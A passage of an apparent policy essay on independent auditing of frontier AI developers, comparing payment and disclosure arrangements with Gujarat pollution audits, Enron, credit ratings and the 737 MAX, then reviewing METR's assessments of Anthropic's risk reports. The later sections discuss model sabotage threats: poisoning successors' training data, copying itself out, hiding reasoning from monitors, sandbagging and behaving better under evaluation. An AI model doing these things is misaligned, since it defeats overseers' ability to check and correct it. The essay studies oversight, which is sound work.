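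Current arrangements fall well short of this. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company can also narrow an assessor's access before the assessor has found anything. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the agreements narrower than the pledge, while welcoming the choice of assessors.

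A developer can still hinder an assessor who has guaranteed access by answering slowly or sending the least useful documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. A legal mandate such as Illinois's, which has its own independence clause, helps the profession more than it helps any particular auditor, because a developer that has to hire an auditor every year can still replace one it dislikes.

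### Who pays and who chooses

Payment models differ in who pays and who picks the assessor, and who picks probably matters more. MINT Research reports that Brundage, when asked how to finance audits at scale, suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that the field should choose a policy deliberately, because otherwise it could end up relying on developers' money and weak standards.

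| Model | Who pays | Who usually chooses | Whom the assessor has reason to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers jointly, by agreement | The fund | The fund's managers and largest contributors |
| Levy | Developers, by law | A regulator or public fund | The body that spends the levy |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A government agency | Officials and ministers |
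| Insurer pays | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer |
| Random assignment | Any of the above | A lottery among qualified assessors | Whoever decides who qualifies |

The advantage of having the auditee pay is that it requires no new institution. Developers can start immediately, and funding grows with the number of audits. But this arrangement is the most exposed to fee pressure and to developers shopping for a lenient assessor.

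Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed case for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so if one company supplies a third of the money, the fund's managers may hesitate to appoint an assessor it strongly dislikes. Koivula and Tlaie would also let industry help write the rules on who qualifies as an assessor.

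A levy could raise the same sum without giving companies the option to stop paying. It would need legislation, and the few large companies paying it would still lobby over the rate and how the money is spent. But an assessor would have much less to fear from any one of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to fund and accredit assessors. This would end the reliance on vendors chosen by the companies, but assessors would depend heavily on that body.

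Public funding removes commercial pressure but can expose an assessor to political pressure, as the American centre's small budget and unpublished reports suggest. Having several funders reduces the risk from any one of them. METR combines donations from foundations and individuals with money from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office, so no single funder could easily close it.

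Insurers have a direct interest in accurate assessments, because they lose money if a false clean report leads them to insure a dangerous company. Koivula and Tlaie trace this idea to the German steam-boiler associations that formed after an explosion in 1865 and combined inspection with insurance. But boilers fail one at a time, whereas an AI failure could affect customers all over the world at once. An insurer also has no financial stake in damage above its policy limit, and the damage from the worst AI risks would far exceed any likely limit. Insurers seem better suited to checking for ordinary failures, such as leaked data or deleted files, than for catastrophes. Even this role depends on knowing who is liable, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

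When assessors are assigned at random, their findings this year don't affect whether they get work next year. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. But random assignment requires several assessors who can do the same job, and frontier AI has few. It might work now for security and governance audits, which many firms can perform, but not yet for specialised tests of deception or biological risk.

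None of these models by itself gives an assessor access, so reforming payment without secure access would leave developers with much of their current influence.

### Who controls the report

An assessor can do her work independently and still have no control over what the public reads. The most restrictive contracts let the developer approve or block publication. METR had no right to disclose its findings from its early pilots, and some later agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. When AVERI ran a pilot test of a Google model in the summer of 2026, it gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Keeping the results confidential was reasonable for a trial of a new testing method, but routine assessments handled this way would be of little use to the public.

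The agreements for METR's Frontier Risk Report were an improvement because companies could not veto the public report. METR showed them a draft a week before publication as notice. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. Assessors make mistakes too, so this seems right as long as companies can't use the process to negotiate the conclusions.

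Companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note. Where there is no note, readers can therefore tell that METR thought nothing highly relevant was missing, but they can't tell how much the companies removed.

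Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR had already given each participant a private report by that stage, so a company could have read its own assessment and then withdrawn. The public report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part. This is a simple form of auditor shopping, because a company can discard an assessment it doesn't like without the public learning that it existed. METR may have needed to offer these terms to get companies to join a first trial, but they would undermine a permanent system.

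Confidentiality rules make such gaps harder to discover. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts the most sensitive facts, including which developer METR is working with on an unreleased model, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. METR also tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, so an employee may know that a developer's public statement is misleading and be unable to say so. An assessor that ignored such rules would soon lose access.

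When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October 2026, it kept the power to require some redactions, and it used that power on METR's assessment the following month. Developers need some power to redact so they can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from attackers. But a contract can limit redactions to stated grounds, such as security and personal privacy, and let someone other than the developer settle disputes.

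An assessor's right to disclose a redaction matters almost as much as her right to resist it. At a minimum, she should be able to state how much the developer removed, what it broadly concerned, and whether the published evidence still supports her conclusion. This reveals no secrets, and it gives the developer a reason to redact sparingly, because a notice that important evidence is missing may hurt the developer more than the evidence would have. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, presumably including the terms of redaction.

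In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gives another reason to publish as much evidence as possible. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is so young that companies seldom make claims an auditor could cleanly verify, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgments. Published evidence also makes an assessor's independence less critical, because others can check whether the assessor's conclusion follows from it.

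Some evidence will have to stay secret, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then compare it with the redacted version to see whether the developer had removed dangerous details or merely embarrassing ones.

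## The record of paid auditors and self-certification in other industries

Other industries have let companies hire their own auditors or certify their own products for decades. Most of the evidence about the results comes from scandals, which can show how a check failed but not how often such checks fail or whether a different arrangement would have worked better. One experiment in India tested a different arrangement for checks on pollution.

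### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the original scheme the factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

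Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the board to run a new audit system alongside the old one in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Plants in the new system couldn't choose their auditor and were assigned one at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically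 about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of airborne particle readings as over the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent over it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29 per cent of readings.

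The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so recruiting better auditors can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of re-checks.

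Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 per cent. This estimate is less reliable than the one for false reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. It drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

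The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants just over the limit had little reason to clean up, even after the board could trust the readings.

The treatment combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whose work nobody re-checked, and an auditor who depended on plants for work would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They have weaker evidence on individual changes. Just as the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Auditors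 under the old rules also seem to have become more accurate after someone re-checked one of their plants.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice in the assignments. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the revised scheme also has a set fee and re-checks. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that two years of data can't rule out that auditors and re-checkers will eventually collude.

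The finding that applies best to AI is that the same auditors behaved differently once they no longer depended on the plant. It is also a reason to be less confident in rotation and licensing, since the original scheme had both. Re-checks are harder to apply to AI, because two competent assessors can disagree about a risk without either of them cheating, whereas two laboratories measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. A second assessor could still repeat a test, or check that a filter was running on the day in question.

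The number of assessments matters too. If re-checkers choose 20 per cent of visits at random, an auditor who falsifies $n$ visits gets caught in the sample at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

If 20 per cent of reports are re-checked at random, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one re-checked, but an auditor who files two has only a 36 per cent chance. An AI assessor may complete only a few large assessments a year, so the same re-check rate would deter it much less. With so few assessments, re-checkers might need to cover part of every one.

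### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships called LJM that dealt almost entirely with Enron, and these deals let Enron report higher earnings and lower debt. A U.S. Senate investigation found that Enron's board had knowingly let the company use LJM and other vehicles to move at least $27 billion, almost half its assets, off its balance sheet. When Enron unwound one group of LJM deals, it recorded a loss of $710 million. Fastow told the board that he had made $45 million from a $5 million investment in the partnerships.

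Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it advice. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An inquiry for Enron's board found evidence that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities, and that it had earned $5.7 million in fees connected with Enron's partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen dismissed the inquiry as "nothing more than a self-review", which was a fair objection, but the firm had itself audited deals it had advised on.

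Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had some 85,000 staff and a great deal to lose, but the threat of ruin did not deter it, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year. The partners who handled Enron risked losing a major client immediately if they objected, while the whole firm shared the risk of exposure. Penalties for an organisation that assesses risk may therefore deter less than their size suggests, unless they also reach the people who make the judgments.

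Enron had several other layers of oversight. The board's finance committee had asked for quarterly reviews of the LJM deals but held only one, working from a two-page list. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* describes failures by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stock analysts and credit rating agencies. All of them relied heavily on the accounts that Andersen had approved, so their errors were far from independent.

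### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It made a committee of the board, not the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. But the client still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left that out of the Act. Writing in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

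The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Its most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that an auditor signed off without enough evidence to support the opinion. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
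| EY alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The figures for all firms come from the PCAOB and Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The others come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate how common poor work is. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the profession's own body, reports that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts.

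The sharp fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, while the PCAOB's chairman says the board is still trying to identify the causes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspector became more lenient. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the public can't see whether the board removed any. The post puts the odds of the Big Four improving this much by chance at 1 in 14,000, which makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections became more lenient.

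The difficulty is that a deficiency rate combines two unknowns. If $f$ is the share of inspected audits that are really deficient and $s$ is the share of those that the inspector finds and reports, then

$$\text{published rate} = f \times s$$

The rate of serious mistakes the PCAOB reported in Big Four audits fell by 60 per cent. Auditors may have made fewer mistakes, the PCAOB may have reported a smaller share of them, or both. For example, the rate would fall by 60 per cent if auditors made 30 per cent fewer mistakes and the share reported fell by 43 per cent. A similar body supervising AI assessors would need some way to check its own inspectors, such as giving two teams the same file.

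Financial auditors have detailed standards to work to, and false accounts tend to be exposed when the company runs out of money. An AI assessor who wrongly calls a catastrophic risk low may never be proved wrong. But PCAOB inspectors mainly ask whether the auditor had enough evidence at the time, which they can judge without knowing whether the auditor's conclusion was right. They could ask the same of someone who reviews a developer's risk report, if they had a standard for what counts as enough. AI assessors have barely begun to write the kind of standard that accountants have spent decades developing.

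### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies still graded Enron's debt as a sound investment four days before the company went bankrupt. Sarbanes-Oxley required the SEC to study the agencies but didn't reform them. The agencies depended on fees from the companies and banks whose debt they rated. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security could seek opinions from several agencies and pay only for the ones it used. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

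Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest issuers' fees influenced credit ratings. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than some of its ratings reflected. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to require payment upfront, which weakened their incentive to win a fee by offering a better grade, but issuers still chose the agency.

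Bad models also contributed, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. Suppose a security is backed by ten loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and loses money if four or more default. If defaults are independent, it loses money about 1.3 per cent of the time. But if house prices have a 10 per cent chance of falling, and each loan's chance of default is 55 per cent when they fall and 5 per cent otherwise, the security loses money about 9 per cent of the time, even though each loan's average chance of default is still 10 per cent. A rater who had only seen prices rise would have little data to tell the two cases apart.

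Of the cases here, this one probably resembles AI most closely. The products were new and complicated, the recent record did not include the worst outcome, and sellers could choose among a few assessors. Developers also combine safeguards, such as refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, and an assessor who multiplied their failure rates would make the same mistake as the raters. Paying the assessor differently would not correct this error, so the assessor's competence needs a separate check, such as publishing the assumptions so that others can challenge them.

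Credit ratings are easier to check than AI risk assessments because researchers can compare the grades of thousands of securities with whether they eventually paid out or defaulted. No comparable set of outcomes exists for severe AI risks.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have long delegated some certification work to manufacturers' employees, because manufacturers have more engineers and know their aircraft better. Under an older arrangement, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed these employees, who reported to it directly. From 2009 Boeing ran its own unit for this work, so the employees acting for the FAA reported to Boeing managers.

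The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to correct it, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

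Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about excessive self-certification and commercial influence over safety. Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, because it wanted to avoid costly new simulator training for pilots. The House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

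Delegation did the most harm in how hazards were classified. Boeing's analysis rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed a simpler design and led to less FAA scrutiny. The company's own judgment therefore helped determine how closely anyone else would examine the system, and an AI developer's own tests can have the same effect. The late change to MCAS is also similar to a developer altering a model after its evaluation.

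The regulator failed as well. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing the company employees who act on its behalf and banned interference with their work.

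This comparison with AI has limits. Aviation engineers already knew that a single faulty sensor should not be able to cause a disaster, so investigators could point to a principle that Boeing had neglected. AI assessors have few such principles. The FAA could also keep the MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months while a repair was made and tested. Nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once someone has copied its weights.

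### Product-testing laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894, and its system has lasted even though manufacturers pay for the testing. Fire insurers backed it in its early years because unsafe wiring cost them money. UL's engineers test a sample product against a published standard and, if it passes, allow the manufacturer to use the UL mark. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the products on the line match the sample.

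Several conditions probably made this work. UL had many clients and could afford to lose one, but its income depended on insurers, shops and officials trusting its mark. The tests were public and repeatable, so a rival laboratory could expose a false pass. Faulty appliances caused fires that were frequent and small enough for engineers to investigate them and tighten the standards. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they audit hire them. They add that concentration alone has not been enough in recent American history. No experiment has measured how many fires UL prevented.

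UL's factory visits are the practice that AI assessors could copy most directly. An inspector could, without notice, take a copy of the model that customers are using and compare it with the one that assessors tested. UL's commercial conditions are harder to reproduce. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one as a client would hurt an assessor far more than losing a kettle manufacturer would hurt UL.

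### Why a certificate transfers badly

People often want AI models to carry something like the UL mark, a simple statement that a model has passed. A passing threshold is useful if experience shows that products above it rarely cause harm. Severe AI risks don't provide that experience. Suppose that five developers each run one approved model for ten years, for a total of 50 model-years. If the certifier is doing well and each model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of a clean record is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95 per cent. If the certifier is doing badly and the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the threshold was set correctly, and the only other evidence the record could provide would be a catastrophe.

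Near misses and smaller failures would provide faster feedback, as they do in aviation, but only for dangers that give some warning. Evidence from earlier years also becomes weaker as models change, because a biology test that was difficult for one model may be trivial for its successor. UL doesn't have this problem with kettles, which it can keep testing against much the same standard.

A single pass mark also concentrates the pressure on assessors at that mark. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a small lie had the largest effect on the verdict. An AI assessor could instead report how much the evidence supports, what she could not examine and which changes would invalidate the finding. She could still slant each of these statements, but a second assessor could check them one by one. Someone would still have to decide whether to release the system, and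 could set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would cause.

Pass-or-fail checks suit narrower facts, such as whether a classifier was running on every channel, because these have definite answers that someone else can confirm. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have failed that check for eleven months, regardless of what anyone believed about the overall risk.

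## What outsiders found when they checked developers' assessments

Nobody can yet compare AI risk assessments with a record of disasters, but in a few cases an outsider has examined a developer's evidence and published an opinion on it. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic wrote all the reports. In four reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk but found problems with Anthropic's argument. In one of those four, METR thought the evidence was too weak to establish the conclusion.

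### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

In their pilot report, Bowman and colleagues judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not fully negligible. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including a model doing deliberately poor safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, and copying itself out of the company and continuing to run.

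Their argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR saw the unredacted report, the draft internal review, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not passed the company's autonomy threshold. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's own assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them, but it could not publish the answers. METR then followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what had happened to a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

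METR graded 16 claims separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found a significant problem with the reasoning or evidence for five of the 16, but no problem was severe enough to overturn the main conclusion.

The most important disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought. Anthropic's tests would not necessarily have exposed this. METR considered it unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility made it slightly less confident in the report's conclusion.

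METR also made smaller criticisms. Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff give weak models fewer opportunities to do damage. METR pointed out that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity, or trying to mislead researchers about the trend.

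Anthropic revised its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The difference understates the changes, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic fixed other problems that METR had raised in conversation. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement to the public version that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR judged the redactions small and justified.

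The final review includes only the disagreements that remained at the end of the process. METR also published the earlier count, so readers can tell that there were originally more, but not what all of them were.

The review also shows how loosely people use risk labels. METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low", and later in the same document that it was "very low". Anthropic treated these as separate ratings when it moved from one to the other in August 2026.

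METR treated the pilot as a step towards proper scrutiny. It warned at the time that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. That limitation is consistent with the lowest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR received an unredacted copy and other internal material, and also used its own measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete. According to its full review, METR also used some preliminary results from tests it had not released.

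METR agreed with the conclusion but had more doubts about the argument than before. It was mainly concerned about the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for misaligned behaviour. If Opus 4.6 recognised these tests and behaved better in them, the results would be too reassuring. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

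Ecologists use the same kind of inference to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose that a company's tests find 30 kinds of misbehaviour, and an outsider searching independently finds 10, of which the company had already found 6. The company's tests then seem to catch about 60 per cent of what is there, so the total is probably about

$$\frac{30 \times 10}{6} = 50$$

The two searches together found 34, so about 16 remain. These figures are invented, and METR published no such estimate. If both sides tend to look in the same places, the true total is higher. A company can't easily make this calculation alone, because it requires a second search by people who don't share the company's assumptions.

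METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March supports the release decision less than it might seem.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. It published both reviews but told readers to rely on the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This practice is simple and useful because readers can judge how good the company's work was before an outsider helped improve it.

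### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It reviewed the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, along with internal tests and monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. METR saw some of this non-public material, partly through other work with the company, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

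METR judged in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even a perfectly designed survey of 16 people can't rule out much. If Anthropic picked the 16 at random and all of them say that a model can't do their job, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues could still disagree (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval, $1 - 0.05^{1/16}$). With 15 answers, the figure is 18 per cent, so the miscount hardly affected the result, though a published risk report should not contain such an error.

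METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had structured its argument around whether a model could fully automate research. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer with an argument that didn't establish it. That did no harm in this case, but the same argument could give the wrong answer about a stronger model.

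As in March, METR reviewed the original text and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to change the public report. Even after the revisions, METR's main concern was still that the survey provided little information about the overall risk. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

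The review appeared on 8 May, about three months after the report. A new major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so the next one is nearly due by the time a review this slow is published.

### Just under two

By August 2026, the question METR had raised about partial automation was central to Anthropic's report. Anthropic thought the danger might begin with "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). The company judged that it had not reached this threshold and rated the risk "low", but said it was less confident than before. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure much further improvement.

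Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR did its own calculation with the private figures, one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97.

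The public statement accurately described the central estimate. But a reader would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that a comfortable gap remained, and an estimate of 1.97 leaves almost none. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The company had stated its uncertainty clearly in private but less so in public, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

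METR had Anthropic's private report and extensive other internal data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met that threshold.

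METR's disagreement was therefore about whether a model had crossed a threshold, not about how dangerous the model was. This may matter more in practice, because thresholds oblige a company to act. Anthropic also set the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. An assessor who asks only whether a model has crossed the current threshold accepts the company's choice of where to put it.

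### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR published that review together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which its staff tried to measure the speed-up themselves instead of judging Anthropic's argument about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use, mostly for data analysis.

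The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had risen in two periods:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{growth rate since October 2025}}{\text{growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that it was above two is between about 40 and 56 per cent, depending on the distribution's assumed shape.

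Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation matters because any error in the earlier rate directly affects the ratio. If Anthropic had actually been improving 25 per cent faster than the early scores suggest, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

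Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most, but apparently not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. So whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold could depend on whether the threshold counts every cause of faster progress or only AI.

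AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. He also notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

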